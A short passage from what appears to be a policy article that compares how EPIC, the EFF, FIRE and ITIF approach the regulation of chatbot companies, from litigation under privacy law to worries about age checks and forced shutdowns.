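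Civil-liberties groups are divided over regulation. EPIC supports strong regulation and has published a guide to using existing privacy and consumer laws against chatbot companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and FIRE worry more about what governments might do, and oppose age checks or forced shutdowns that would restrict lawful speech. Under ITIF's approach, companies would decide what counts as safe, at least at first, while EPIC's relies more on courts to decide after someone has been hurt.
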